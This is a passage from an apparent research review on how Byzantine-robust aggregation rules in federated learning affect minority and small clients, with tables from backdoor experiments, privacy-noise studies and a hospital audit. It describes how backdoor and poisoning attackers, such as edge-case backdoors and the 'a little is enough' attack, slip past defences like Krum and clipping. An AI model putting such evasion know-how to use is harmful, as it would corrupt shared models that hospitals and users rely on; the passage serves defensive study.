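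Some schemes, such as FLTrust and the one in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), assume that the server has trusted data. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* argues that the server can't always have such data, since examples that resemble the clients' private data raise the same privacy concerns that led people to use federated learning. Rance and Svoboda tried a filter that tests each update's effect on fairness, but found that it can also reject a client whose data the model needs.

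Other clients with similar data can help too. Suppose a seventh client joins the OR example and also teaches the model that (1, 0) gives 1. If the server knows there is at most one attacker, at least one of these two clients must be honest, so their shared answer must be right. In general, if there are at most f attackers, any group of more than f clients that agree must include an honest one.

This only helps if the server has a reliable limit on the number of attackers and a rule that uses it. If the operator allows for two attackers, the two clients could both be malicious, and the server again can't tell whether they are honest. An attacker can also fake a group of clients more easily among phones than among hospitals. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that malware can infect millions of phones, so an attacker could imitate a sizeable minority.

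Records from many rounds help with a different problem, the noise in clients' updates. In each round, a client's update partly reflects the random batch of examples it trained on. Attackers can hide small changes in this noise, and the changes add up over time. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that clients can counter this by sending a running average of their recent gradients, known as momentum. Averaging reduces the noise, so honest updates cluster together and attackers' changes are harder to hide.

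Averaging doesn't remove real differences between clients, though. A hospital with unusual patients is unusual in every round, and an attacker can keep imitating it. Allouah and colleagues therefore expect noise reduction to help little when clients' data differ. In the OR example, the sixth client's history would look the same whether the client was honest or not.

Records can help the filter in the earlier illustration, depending on why it flags 40% of minority clients. If each minority client has an independent 40% chance of being flagged in each round, the server can count flags. Over 20 rounds, an attacker would receive about 18 flags and a minority client about 8. Expelling only clients with at least 13 flags would catch more than 99.9% of attackers and wrongly expel about 2% of minority clients. But if the filter flags the same four minority clients every time, because their data are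 the most unusual, those four would receive 20 flags each, more than a typical attacker.

If a defence expelled clients after their first flag, and flags were independent from round to round, only 0.6% of minority clients would remain after ten rounds, compared with 90% of majority clients.

Records are most useful when the clients are organisations that take part in every round. A phone may take part only once, so the server has no history for it. The attacker that Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe may also leave no history, since it needs only one round to plant its backdoor.

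## What do simulated experiments show about rare and minority data?

In a live system, nobody knows for certain which clients are honest, so it is hard to measure how often a defence mistakes an honest client for an attacker. Most researchers therefore simulate federated learning by splitting a public dataset among imaginary clients, giving some of them rare data and making others attack. They then know which clients are honest and can repeat the training with and without the defence.

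### One airline's planes

An early experiment of this kind came from research on attacks. In 2020, Wang and colleagues proposed edge-case backdoors, which attach false labels to inputs so rare that hardly any honest client trains on them with the correct label.

The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes and trucks. The collection has no pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, so they downloaded 245 and had the attacker label them as trucks. They also gave some of these pictures, correctly labelled as airplanes, to 10 honest clients out of 200. The server drew ten clients per round, and the researchers counted how often the defences Krum and Multi-Krum accepted each client's update.

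Krum never chose any of the ten clients. This is unlikely to be chance, because a rule that chose at random would pick one of them in about 5% of rounds and would have only a 0.6% chance of missing them all for 100 rounds. Multi-Krum accepted them occasionally, but only when several of them appeared in the same round. If the server draws clients at random, each of the ten would be the only one of them present in about 65% of its rounds, and Multi-Krum would reject its update in those rounds.

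Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy. They divided CIFAR-10 at random among 90 clients, all of which took part in every round. One honest client also got 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from the airline WOW. An attacker with mislabelled photographs of Southwest planes took part in 50 consecutive rounds.

Krum kept out the attacker, so the backdoor failed. It also kept out the client with the WOW planes, and the final model was bad at recognising them. Without a defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor. The accuracy-parity ratio was lower with Krum, although the paper shows the ratios only as curves.

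This is good evidence for both parts of the claim about minority clients, since the client lost its influence and the model then failed on its data. But the experiment is close to a worst case. Krum discards 89 of the 90 updates in every round, more than any other common rule. This does little harm to the other clients, because their data resemble those of whichever client Krum chooses. The WOW planes weren't part of CIFAR-10, so the model could learn about them only from this client.

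The client also had far more data than the others, which may partly explain why Krum rejected it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, or about 556 per client, so the extra 588 gave this client more than twice as many as any other client. The paper's appendix shows that clients with more data end up further from the starting point. Krum might therefore also have rejected a client with 588 extra images of ordinary CIFAR-10 planes, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

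The same problem affects the Southwest test to a lesser degree. Wang and colleagues turned their training photographs into 784 images by rotating them. If they shared these equally among the attacker and the ten honest clients, each client got about 71 of them in addition to an average of 250 other images.

### Honest clients as protection against backdoors

A defence that excludes honest clients with rare data can also make a backdoor easier to plant. Wang and colleagues repeated their attacks with the attacker holding 100%, 50% or 10% of the rare examples and honest clients holding the rest, correctly labelled. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as honest clients held more of the examples, though it was still fairly strong at 50%. Their explanation is that honest training on the rare examples erases the backdoor.

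Whether it matters that a defence excludes honest clients depends on whether it also stops the attacker. An attacker that could only change its training data produced large, unusual updates, which Krum and Multi-Krum blocked on the image task but norm clipping and the geometric median didn't. The two rules that blocked the attacker were also the ones that kept out honest clients with pictures of the same planes.

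A more capable attacker controls the client's software as well. In the experiments, this attacker repeatedly pulled its model back to within a fixed distance of the shared model during training, so that its update looked ordinary. With careful tuning, the attack got past every defence tested. Krum even strengthened it, because when Krum selects the attacker's update, it discards all the others. In that case, the defence excludes minority clients' updates without protecting anyone.

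### Comparisons of several defences

Krum is so severe that its effects are a poor guide to those of other rules. Roszel, Norvill and State (2022), in *An Analysis of Byzantine-Tolerant Aggregation Mechanisms on Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*, compared Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and norm clipping against backdoor attackers who took part at fixed intervals. Only one defence stopped the attacks in every scenario, and they report a "significant fairness issue". Their abstract doesn't identify the defence or give the size of the fairness problem, so the study supports the general concern but doesn't help estimate how large the harm is.

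*On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) reports the broadest comparison, covering six robust methods on three image datasets in several networks with no central server. Each client sends its model to its neighbours and combines the models it receives with its own, so every client runs the defence for itself.

All six methods gave worse group fairness than weighted averaging, even when there were no attackers, so attacks can't be the only cause. Fairness got worse still under two sophisticated attacks. In ALIE ("a little is enough"), attackers send values slightly off the average but within the normal spread of honest updates, so an attacker can look more ordinary than an honest minority client. In Dissensus, attackers try to stop neighbouring clients from agreeing on a model.

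A simple example shows why the layout of the network can matter. Suppose ten clients stand in a ring, each connected to two neighbours, and a parameter has the value 1.0 at nine of them and 4.0 at the other. If each client averages its own value with its neighbours' values, the atypical client and both its neighbours move to 2.0. If each takes the median instead, all ten end up at 1.0, including the atypical client, because its neighbours' two values outnumber its own.

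Now suppose two clients have 4.0. If they are on opposite sides of the ring, the median again gives 1.0 everywhere. If they are next to each other, each takes the median of two values of 4.0 and one of 1.0, so both stay at 4.0 while everyone else stays at 1.0. The pair keep a model that suits them, but they and the other clients learn nothing from each other. If all ten clients were connected to one another, the median would be 1.0 for everyone.

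The result was consistent across six methods, so it is hard to attribute to one badly designed rule. But the abstract gives no effect sizes, so the loss of fairness could be anywhere from trivial to severe. According to the abstract, some defences did much worse than others on fairness, or at least "degrade fairness" unequally, so there may be a defence that reduces fairness only slightly.

The paper argues that defences penalise minority clients by treating statistical deviation as a sign of attack. That is plausible, but worse group fairness doesn't prove it. Any rule that discards information may make a model less accurate, and accuracy may fall most for groups with few examples even if the rule never singles out their clients. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing each defence with a rule that discards the same number of clients at random.

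### When a defence reverses a minority's influence

*The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning* (Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2021) is an older and smaller study, but more useful for effect sizes. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu measured the gap in accuracy between the class a model recognises best and the one it recognises worst. They trained image classifiers with ten clients, one of which planted a backdoor, and averaged the results over five runs.

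Their defence, called robust learning rate, looks only at whether clients want to raise or lower each parameter:

step = average update, if |Σₖ sign(Δₖ)| ≥ θ
step = −(average update), otherwise

Here sign(Δₖ) is +1 if client k's update would raise the parameter and −1 if it would lower it, and θ is a threshold the operator sets. If too few clients agree on the direction, the server moves the parameter the opposite way. This is meant to undo changes that only a few clients submit, since a backdoor is usually such a change.

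A change that matters only to a minority can look the same. Suppose one client sends +4.0 for a parameter that barely affects the other nine, of which four send +0.01 and five send −0.01. The signs add up to 0 and the average is +0.399. With any threshold above 0, the server moves the parameter by −0.399. The minority client's relative influence is then −1, so it would have been better off if the server had ignored it. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and clipping rules cannot make a client's relative influence negative.

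Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu varied how much the clients differed by using a Dirichlet split, a common way to divide a dataset at random into unequal shares. Lower values of a parameter, α, make the shares more unequal. The usual version draws the shares separately for each class. With ten clients, it spreads each class over the equivalent of about 5.5 clients at α = 1, four at α = 0.5 and 2.8 at α = 0.25.

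The table shows results without and with the defence, in per cent, with the attacker present in both cases:

| Data | α | Backdoor success | Overall accuracy | Gap between best and worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 1 | 64.3 → 0.5 | 89.9 → 89.0 | 29.1 → 31.8 |
| Clothing | 0.5 | 69.8 → 3.6 | 89.6 → 88.0 | 32.8 → 32.6 |
| Clothing | 0.25 | 77.3 → 0.4 | 88.5 → 84.1 | 33.9 → 51.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 89.7 → 20.2 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 35.2 → 45.5 |
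| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 90.4 → 13.3 | 74.6 → 69.4 | 32.0 → 63.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 91.5 → 29.9 | 71.8 → 57.1 | 56.5 → 90.3 |

On the clothing images, the defence almost eliminated the backdoor, and the gap hardly changed unless the clients' data were very different. On CIFAR-10, the gap widened at every setting. A gap of 90.3 points means the model was right on at most 9.7% of images in its worst class, no better than guessing among ten classes. At α = 0.5, overall accuracy fell by only 5 points while the gap almost doubled, so an operator who checked only overall accuracy would have missed most of the damage.

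These figures describe classes of images, not clients. When two or three clients hold most of a class's images, those clients are likely to be the ones harmed, but the study didn't measure accuracy for each client. It also didn't report the gap for a run with the defence and no attacker, so readers can't use the table to separate the defence's own effect from its interaction with the attacker.

### Clipping and noise

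Clipping and noise can weaken minority clients' influence on the model, even though they don't reject any client's update. Unfamiliar data tend to produce large updates, which clipping shrinks, and noise can obscure patterns that only a few clients contribute.

*SoftAdaClip* (2025), which proposes a gentler form of clipping, reviews research showing that clipping can turn the combined update towards the majority. Suppose nine majority clients send (1, 0) and one minority client sends (0, 4). The average is (0.9, 0.4), which points 24 degrees away from the majority's direction. If clipping caps each update's length at 1, the minority client's update shrinks to (0, 1) and the average becomes (0.9, 0.1), which is 6 degrees away.

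Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested clipping and noise separately and together. Their main experiment was not federated. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, while other digits kept about 6,000 each. The training method clipped the gradient from every individual image and added noise to the sum. Accuracy on the rare 8s was:

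| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| No clipping or noise | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Both | 77% |

Each step alone cost 4 points, but together they cost 20. Accuracy on the well-represented digits fell only from 99% to 98%.

The sizes of the gradients help explain this. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for the rare 8s had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. Capping the length at 1 cuts a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth of its size, but cuts one of length 3 only to a third.

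Noise matters more after clipping because the gradients are smaller. On average, a batch of 256 images contained about 2.3 rare 8s and 28 of each common digit. After clipping, the rare 8s could together push the model by at most 2.3 in any direction, and each common digit by up to 28, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8. The 8s' gradients were large enough to overcome the noise when they weren't clipped, and even clipped gradients could change parts of the model that no other digit used if no noise was added.

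Training for longer didn't close the gap between the rare and common digits. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened the privacy guarantee. At every privacy level tested, the gap was at least 20 points with clipping and noise, compared with less than 3 points without them.

The effects were similar when models classified faces, with 500 darker-skinned faces among 30,000, and when they judged the sentiment of tweets, with 1,000 in African-American English and 60,000 in standard English. But rarity alone didn't determine which groups lost accuracy. Reptiles were fairly rare in a set of wildlife photographs, yet the model trained with clipping and noise still recognised them well.

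These numbers don't apply directly to defences against poisoning, because a federated server clips a client's whole update rather than the gradient from each example, and a defence often adds much less noise than a privacy guarantee requires. But Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested noise as a defence. Adding noise to the combined model protected against the backdoor, but it lowered accuracy more on Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or overall.

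### Real users, mixed results

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also ran a federated experiment in which each client was a real Reddit user. They trained a next-word predictor on posts by 80,000 users, with 100 users in each round. The server clipped whole updates and added a little noise. Overall accuracy was a little over 18% both with and without these steps.

They then compared users by vocabulary size. The model with clipping and noise did worse for users with 500 to 1,000 different words, about the same for those with large vocabularies, and much better for those with very small ones. (The paper's introduction summarises this as harm to users with bigger vocabularies, which is simpler than the detailed results.)

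The users who gained mostly posted emojis and special symbols. The software replaced all of these with a single marker for unknown words, which made their posts very easy to predict. Clipping and noise pushed the model towards common words and symbols, which suited these users. Although the users were unusual, their data were simple and their updates were probably short. The users who lost were in the middle of the range, so a researcher who looked only at the most unusual vocabularies would have concluded that the defence helped minorities.

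Newer federated studies suggest that noise can worsen fairness without changing average accuracy. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) reports two disparities between demographic groups, one within clients and one across the whole population, at different privacy levels. In the table, ε measures the privacy loss, so a smaller number means stronger privacy:

| ε | Disparity within clients | Disparity overall | Average accuracy |
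|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy limit | 0.019 | 0.015 | 81.3% |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 81.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 81.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.072 | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 81.5% |

Both disparities grew at least fourfold, while accuracy barely changed. However, the models already included a correction for group fairness, so the noise may have weakened that correction rather than harmed minorities directly. Even the worst of these results was far better than that of FedAvg without the correction, which had disparities of 0.287 and 0.215 and an accuracy of 84.8%.

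*PUFFLE* (2024) combines privacy protection with a penalty for group disparity during federated training. Clients had lower disparities with both than with privacy protection alone or ordinary training, although the penalty targets disparity across the whole population. This suggests that the disparities from clipping and noise are at least partly avoidable.

### How the choice of minority affects the result

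Apart from the Reddit users, most clients in these experiments are artificial, and how researchers build them can determine the result. A Dirichlet split changes how many examples of each class a client has, but not what the examples look like, because every client's cats, for instance, come from the same collection. Real hospitals, like those in Malkani's study, can also differ in their patients and equipment.

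Researchers who construct a minority client also decide how much the model's accuracy depends on its data. The WOW planes made up more than half of one client's images and appeared nowhere else, so excluding that client was bound to hurt accuracy on them. If Wang and colleagues had instead given the client 588 more pictures of the kinds of planes already in CIFAR-10, Krum might have rejected it just as often with almost no effect on accuracy. Rance and Svoboda also gave one client the only examples of an input that their model needed. Such experiments prove that harm is possible, but they can't show how many real minority clients hold data that the model needs and no other client has.

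The athlete experiment by Khandpur Singh and colleagues used a real demographic group as its minority, but the researchers chose to put South Asian athletes and other athletes in separate clients. If every client had held a mixture, rejecting a client would have removed data from both groups.

Test sets made by hand can contain fewer independent images than their size suggests. Wang and colleagues tested the Southwest backdoor on 196 images, but these were 49 photographs, each shown at four rotations. If a model recognises half of the photographs, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 49 independent images, twice what it would be for 196. The rotated copies also include planes flying straight up or upside down, which few users are likely to photograph.

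Results can also vary widely between runs. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu ran each experiment five times. On the clothing images with α = 0.25 and no attacker or defence, the gap between classes averaged 45.8 points with a standard deviation of 25.6, so a single run could easily have given a gap of 25 or 70 points.

The largest effects in these experiments are too big to dismiss as chance. On CIFAR-10 with α = 0.25, the defence raised the gap by 33.8 points, with a standard error of about 9. But on the clothing images with α = 1, the rise was 2.7 points with a standard error of 3.3, so five runs are too few to show whether the defence had any effect there. A small harm or benefit to minority clients could go unnoticed in an experiment of this size.

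## What happens when the clients are real hospitals?

When the clients are real hospitals, researchers don't have to construct the minority clients themselves. Few researchers have tested defences this way. The most thorough attempt is the audit that Malkani published in November 2026, which compared eight aggregation rules on three of the medical datasets from *FLamby*:

| Data | Clients | Largest share of training data | Smallest share | Model | Score |
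|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4 hospitals | Cleveland, 40.9% | Switzerland, 6.2% | Logistic regression | Accuracy |
| Breast cancer survival | 6 regions | Northeast, 28.6% | Canada, 4.6% | Linear survival model | C-index |
| Skin lesions | 6 centres | Centre 0, 53.4% | Centre 5, 1.9% | Linear classifier on fixed image features | Balanced accuracy |

The C-index is the share of patient pairs in which the model correctly predicts who will die sooner. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each type of lesion, so rare types count as much as common ones.

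The audit took 54,214 training runs. Malkani tested every rule both with sites weighted equally and with sites weighted by data size, except Krum, which ignores data size. Every site attacked alone, and every pair of sites attacked together. Malkani chose settings such as the learning rate on held-out training data, not the test sets, which makes it harder to tune the result by accident. Some rules could not run because there were too few sites, including Bulyan on all three datasets, and Krum and Multi-Krum on the heart data.

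### Which sites lose influence?

In the clean runs, the server guarded against one attacker although there was none. With equal weights, these sites ended up with the lowest relative influence:

| Rule | Heart | Breast cancer | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Centre 0, 0.63 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
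| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |
| Multi-Krum | Cannot run | West, 0.58 | Centre 3, 0.00 |
| Krum | Cannot run | South, 0.00 | Centre 0, 0.00 |

Under the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and centred clipping, sites whose updates lay farther from the rest tended to get less influence in all three datasets, with rank correlations between −0.49 and −1.00. The discounted sites vary in size. Switzerland is the smallest hospital in the heart data, but centre 0 is by far the largest in the skin data, and West and South are the second and third largest regions in the breast cancer data.

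Under these four rules, the correlation between size and influence was positive in the heart data but negative in the breast cancer data (−0.35 to −0.61) and the skin data (−0.60 to −0.77). These figures come from very few sites. With six sites, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and even a perfect ordering of four hospitals comes up by chance once in 24 tries. The link with distance is still believable because the rules work by distance. But three collaborations are too few to predict whether the next one will discount its large or its small members.

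The skin data also show that a large client can lose much of its influence. Centre 0 holds more than half of the images, but equal weights give each of the six centres 16.7% of the combined update, and the median then cuts centre 0's share to 8%.

### Which sites are served worse?

The next table shows the overall score followed by the score at the worst-served site, again in clean runs with equal weights:

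| Rule | Heart | Breast cancer | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 80.5 / 66.3 | 46.5 / 39.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8 | 79.7 / 64.4 | 44.2 / 37.8 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |
| Multi-Krum | Cannot run | 81.2 / 63.8 | 48.0 / 36.8 |
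| Krum | Cannot run | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |

The median probably helped on the heart data because it reduced Switzerland's influence. Equal weights had given Switzerland a quarter of the update, though it had only 30 training patients. Weighting FedAvg by dataset size cuts Switzerland's share even further, and it raised overall accuracy to 74.3%.

On the skin data, with no attacker present, the median lowered accuracy at the worst-served centre by 6.7 points and overall balanced accuracy by 5.3 points. This harm came from discounting the client with the most images. The smallest centre, centre 5, gained influence under these rules and benefited from them, with its accuracy rising from 76.6% to 91.3% under the geometric median. It has only 88 test images, but a gain of almost 15 points is the opposite of the feared harm to small clients.

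On the skin data, switching from size-weighted FedAvg to an equally weighted median lowered the score by 10.5 points, and about half of that loss came from the equal weighting. FedAvg scored 54.8% with size weighting and 49.6% with equal weights, while the median scored 44.3%.

The breast cancer figures are harder to interpret because the test sets contain only 32 deaths in total and the worst-region score leaves out Canada and Europe. The median lowered the overall score by 2.8 points, while the worst region's score rose slightly.

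Centred clipping did little harm. It scored within 0.2 points of equally weighted FedAvg on the breast cancer and skin data and beat it by 2.5 points on the heart data, and the worst-served site never lost more than 0.3 points. In the heart data, Switzerland still lost about a third of its influence. On the other two datasets, every site kept at least 83% of its normal influence, so clipping barely changed the update. Krum did the most harm, scoring less than half as high as FedAvg on the skin data.

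### When one centre has most of the data

Malkani found a different kind of exclusion when the robust step weighted clients by data size. Centre 0 had more than half of the skin images, so it controlled the weighted median and the weighted geometric median, leaving the other five centres with a relative influence of at most 0.01. Accuracy at Centre 1, which has 3,163 training images, fell from 74.3% under FedAvg weighted by size to 43.1% under the weighted median. At Centre 4, it fell from 48.8% to 33.5%.

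This is the clearest case in hospital data of honest clients losing their influence and then getting a much worse model. But the rule would have ignored those centres even if their updates had been almost identical to centre 0's, so it did not ignore them for being unusual.

Arithmetic also explains why Switzerland had zero influence under the weighted median in the heart data. The weighted median is the value at which the running total of the hospitals' shares passes one half. Any two of Cleveland (40.9%), Hungary (35.4%) and Long Beach (17.5%) exceed one half, while any one of them plus Switzerland (6.2%) stays below it. So the weighted median of the four hospitals is always the plain median of the three larger ones, and no update from Switzerland could have changed it. Accuracy at the worst-served hospital was 58.8% under this rule, 11 points lower than under the median with equal weights.

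When a member leaves a collaboration, one of the remaining hospitals can end up with more than half of the training patients and so control the weighted median. In the heart data, Hungary holds 59.9% of the remaining training patients if Cleveland drops out, and Cleveland holds 63.4% if Hungary drops out.

Malkani also trained models without each hospital in turn and tested them on that hospital's patients. Leaving a hospital out lowered accuracy for its patients by up to 34.4 points in the heart data (for Hungary, under the weighted trimmed mean) and by up to 42.0 points in the skin data. A hospital that stayed out could train its own model, so these figures may overstate how much accuracy it would lose by leaving. But they show how heavily a shared model's accuracy for a hospital can depend on including that hospital's data. With the weighted median or weighted geometric median on the skin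 data, leaving out any of centres 1 to 5 lowered accuracy for its patients by only 0.0 to 0.7 points, because the rule was already ignoring those centres.

### Lost data or attack damage?

When a large hospital turns malicious, the model suffers twice. It receives false updates, and it no longer receives the honest ones that the hospital used to send. A defence can at best prevent the first kind of damage. Malkani separates the two with a leave-out control, a run in which the hospital is absent instead of malicious:

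attacked − clean = (control − clean) + (attacked − control)

The first bracket measures the effect of losing honest data, and the second measures the attacker's damage. The score covers the same remaining hospitals in all three runs. The absent hospital still draws its random batches but doesn't train on them. This keeps the sequence of random numbers the same across runs, so the other hospitals always train on the same batches. The exception is the attack that sends random noise, which uses some of those random numbers itself.

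Take the skin data with centre 0 as the attacker and the equally weighted median as the defence. Removing centre 0 costs the other centres 7.5 points. Turning it malicious costs another 3.8, for a total drop of 11.3. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the defence had failed, when two thirds of the drop would have happened if centre 0 had simply left. With the weighted median, the two figures are 11.4 and 25.1, so in that case most of the damage does come from the attack. Here are the results for the largest sites:

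| Attacker | Median: lost data | Median: attack | Weighted median: lost data | Weighted median: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland (heart) | −19.1 | +0.3 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| Hungary (heart) | −17.6 | −1.6 | 0.0 | −9.8 |
| Northeast (breast cancer) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −4.7 | −7.9 |
| Centre 0 (skin) | −7.5 | −3.8 | −11.4 | −25.1 |

These averages leave out the "a little is enough" attack. In Malkani's version, the attacker starts from the average of all the honest updates, including the one it would have sent if it were honest, so the attack restores some of the missing data's contribution. Including this attack would have distorted the comparison by up to 24.9 points.

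The lost-data figures also indicate the harm from wrongly excluding a client. If a server misjudged centre 0 as malicious and rejected everything it sent, the other five centres would lose roughly the same 7.5 points, apart from any effect on centre 0's own patients. So a defence that rejects an honest client can hurt everyone else too, at least when that client is large. When Malkani removed pairs of skin centres that did not include centre 0, the median lost only 0.3 points on average.

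The loss depends on the aggregation rule as well as the data. Without Cleveland, the median lost 19.1 points but equally weighted FedAvg lost only 8.2. A likely reason is that only Hungary, Long Beach and Switzerland then remain. Most of Hungary's patients don't have heart disease, while most patients at the other two hospitals do. The median counts each hospital once, whatever its size, so on parameters that reflect this difference it will tend to take a value from one of the two smaller hospitals, even though Hungary has most of the remaining patients.

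### An attack that the average hides

With one attacker, averaged over all attacks and possible attackers, equally weighted FedAvg lost 8.8 points on the breast cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data. The robust rules lost 1.5 to 2.9 points on the breast cancer data and 2.2 to 5.5 on the skin data. On the heart data, the equally weighted defences gained almost nothing, ending between 64.1% and 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for FedAvg.

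One attack did damage that these averages don't show. In the "a little is enough" attack, a standard formula sets how far the false values are from the honest average. For collaborations this small, the formula gives a distance of zero, so Malkani also tested a version that puts the false values one standard deviation away on every parameter. On the heart data, this version reduced average accuracy the least of any attack. Under equally weighted FedAvg, the worst honest hospital lost 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error. It lost 9.5 points under the median, 10.0 under the weighted median, and 8.6 under the geometric median.

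An attacker like this can exploit the median because it depends on the order of the values. A false value within the normal range is not extreme enough to be excluded, and it shifts which honest hospital's value ends up in the middle. With only four hospitals, one false value per parameter is enough to do this on many parameters at once. A server that monitors only overall accuracy would not detect the harm to an honest hospital.

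The skin data are more encouraging. Averaged over all the attacks, accuracy at the worst honest centre fell from 45.5% to 38.5% under equally weighted FedAvg, but only from 45.3% to 45.1% under centred clipping. To check whether tiny classes distorted these scores, Malkani raised the minimum number of test images for counting a lesion type at a centre from five to ten. The figures for these two rules changed by at most 0.3 points, even though the smallest centre dropped out of the comparison.

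### Do other tests on natural splits agree?

Malkani worked alone, using linear models on three datasets. A defence might behave differently when every layer of a network can change. On the skin images, training the whole network as *FLamby* prescribes reached 61.5% in two runs, compared with 54.8% for the linear version.

Results from *FedSECA* (2024) help here, because it tested many of the same rules on the same six skin centres while training a full network. Its experiments also include satellite photographs of land use divided among seven geographical regions, which is another natural split. Its score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Without an attack, the results were:

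| Rule | Skin, Malkani (%) | Skin, *FedSECA* (F1) | Satellite, *FedSECA* (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 49.6 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Centred clipping | 49.4 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Trimmed mean | 46.5 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Geometric median | 44.2 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Krum | 23.2 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

On the skin data, the rules rank in the same order with two different models and two different scores, so the performance lost under each rule when there is no attack is unlikely to be a quirk of linear models. On the satellite data, every rule except Krum lowered performance only slightly. Those classes are easy to tell apart, which suggests that a defence can safely discard a good deal of information when the task doesn't need it.

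The two studies reach different results on centred clipping under attack. *FedSECA* made two of the six skin centres malicious and let them see everyone else's updates. The strongest attacks cut F1 under centred clipping to 0.08 and 0.00, as bad as having no defence. Clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction, so two colluding attackers out of six can still pull the model strongly in a harmful direction. Malkani did not try those attacks, so the finding that clipping does little harm in clean runs looks solid, but how well it protects depends on the attacker.

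The rule that *FedSECA* proposes did not collapse under any of the seven attacks on the skin data, but it scored only 0.51 there with no attack. Clients vote on whether each parameter should go up or down, and a client's vote counts for less the more clients it disagrees with. With six clients, a client loses its vote if its update mostly points the opposite way from three others. The server then averages only the values that match the winning direction. The paper suggests that the rule removes fine detail needed to tell similar lesions apart. The scores don't show whether some centres lost more than others, because they all come from one pooled test set.

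Studies of real hospitals often report only pooled scores. In *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024*, Linardos, Pati and colleagues (2025) report on a contest to find the best aggregation method for brain scans from 23 institutions, with no attackers. They warn that methods which favour models close to the average risk overlooking smaller institutions. This concern is reasonable, but they give no scores by institution to test it. The winning method, FedPOD, includes outlying sites that a closely related method, FedPID, leaves out. The two outlined tumours about equally well, so including the outliers did no visible harm, though the methods also differ in other ways.

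Some medical studies don't use natural splits. In *Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting*, Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues (2026) divided brain scans among ten simulated clients. They say their defence still needs testing across several real sites.

The best comparison by centre outside Malkani's audit comes from Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*. Four centres trained a full network to turn MRI scans into artificial CT scans, which doctors can use to plan radiotherapy. The error is in Hounsfield units, the scale of brightness in CT scans, so lower is better. With no attacker, it changed as follows when the server switched from averaging to the median:

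| Centre | Patients | Averaging | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 87.0 | 89.2 |
| B | 14 | 118.8 | 108.6 |
| C | 21 | 95.0 | 98.1 |
| D | 29 | 69.4 | 74.1 |

Centre B is both the smallest and the worst served, and it was the only one that gained. It also had a lower error with the median whenever another centre was the attacker. This fits Malkani's heart and skin results, in which equally weighted medians often helped the worst-off or smallest client. The benefit may come partly from giving each centre an equal vote rather than from the median itself, since averaging probably gave the larger centres more weight. Each centre's test set held about a fifth of its patients, so the result for centre B rests on about three people.

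Raggio and colleagues also replaced one centre's training data with pure noise. When centre D was the attacker, averaging produced useless images, with errors above 740 at every other centre. Using the median instead returned centre A's error to its usual level, but centre C's stayed about 30 units above normal. Raggio and colleagues treat this as damage that the defence failed to prevent. It could equally be due to the loss of centre D's honest data, since D had 29 of the 79 patients at the training centres. Without a control run that leaves out centre D, we can't tell which.

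## Are minority clients better off with no defence?

A defence that lowers a minority client's accuracy may still leave that client better off if an attack would have lowered it more. The alternative, plain averaging, can also make a model less fair, even when every client is honest.

### Averaging without an attacker

Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, trained models on census records held by 51 clients, one for each US state plus Puerto Rico. Each client had 1,000 training records. They compared the model each client could train alone, a model trained on all the records pooled in one place, and a FedAvg model. They then measured the equalized-odds gap on each client's own test data. The averages were:

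| Task and groups compared | Trained alone | Pooled data | FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

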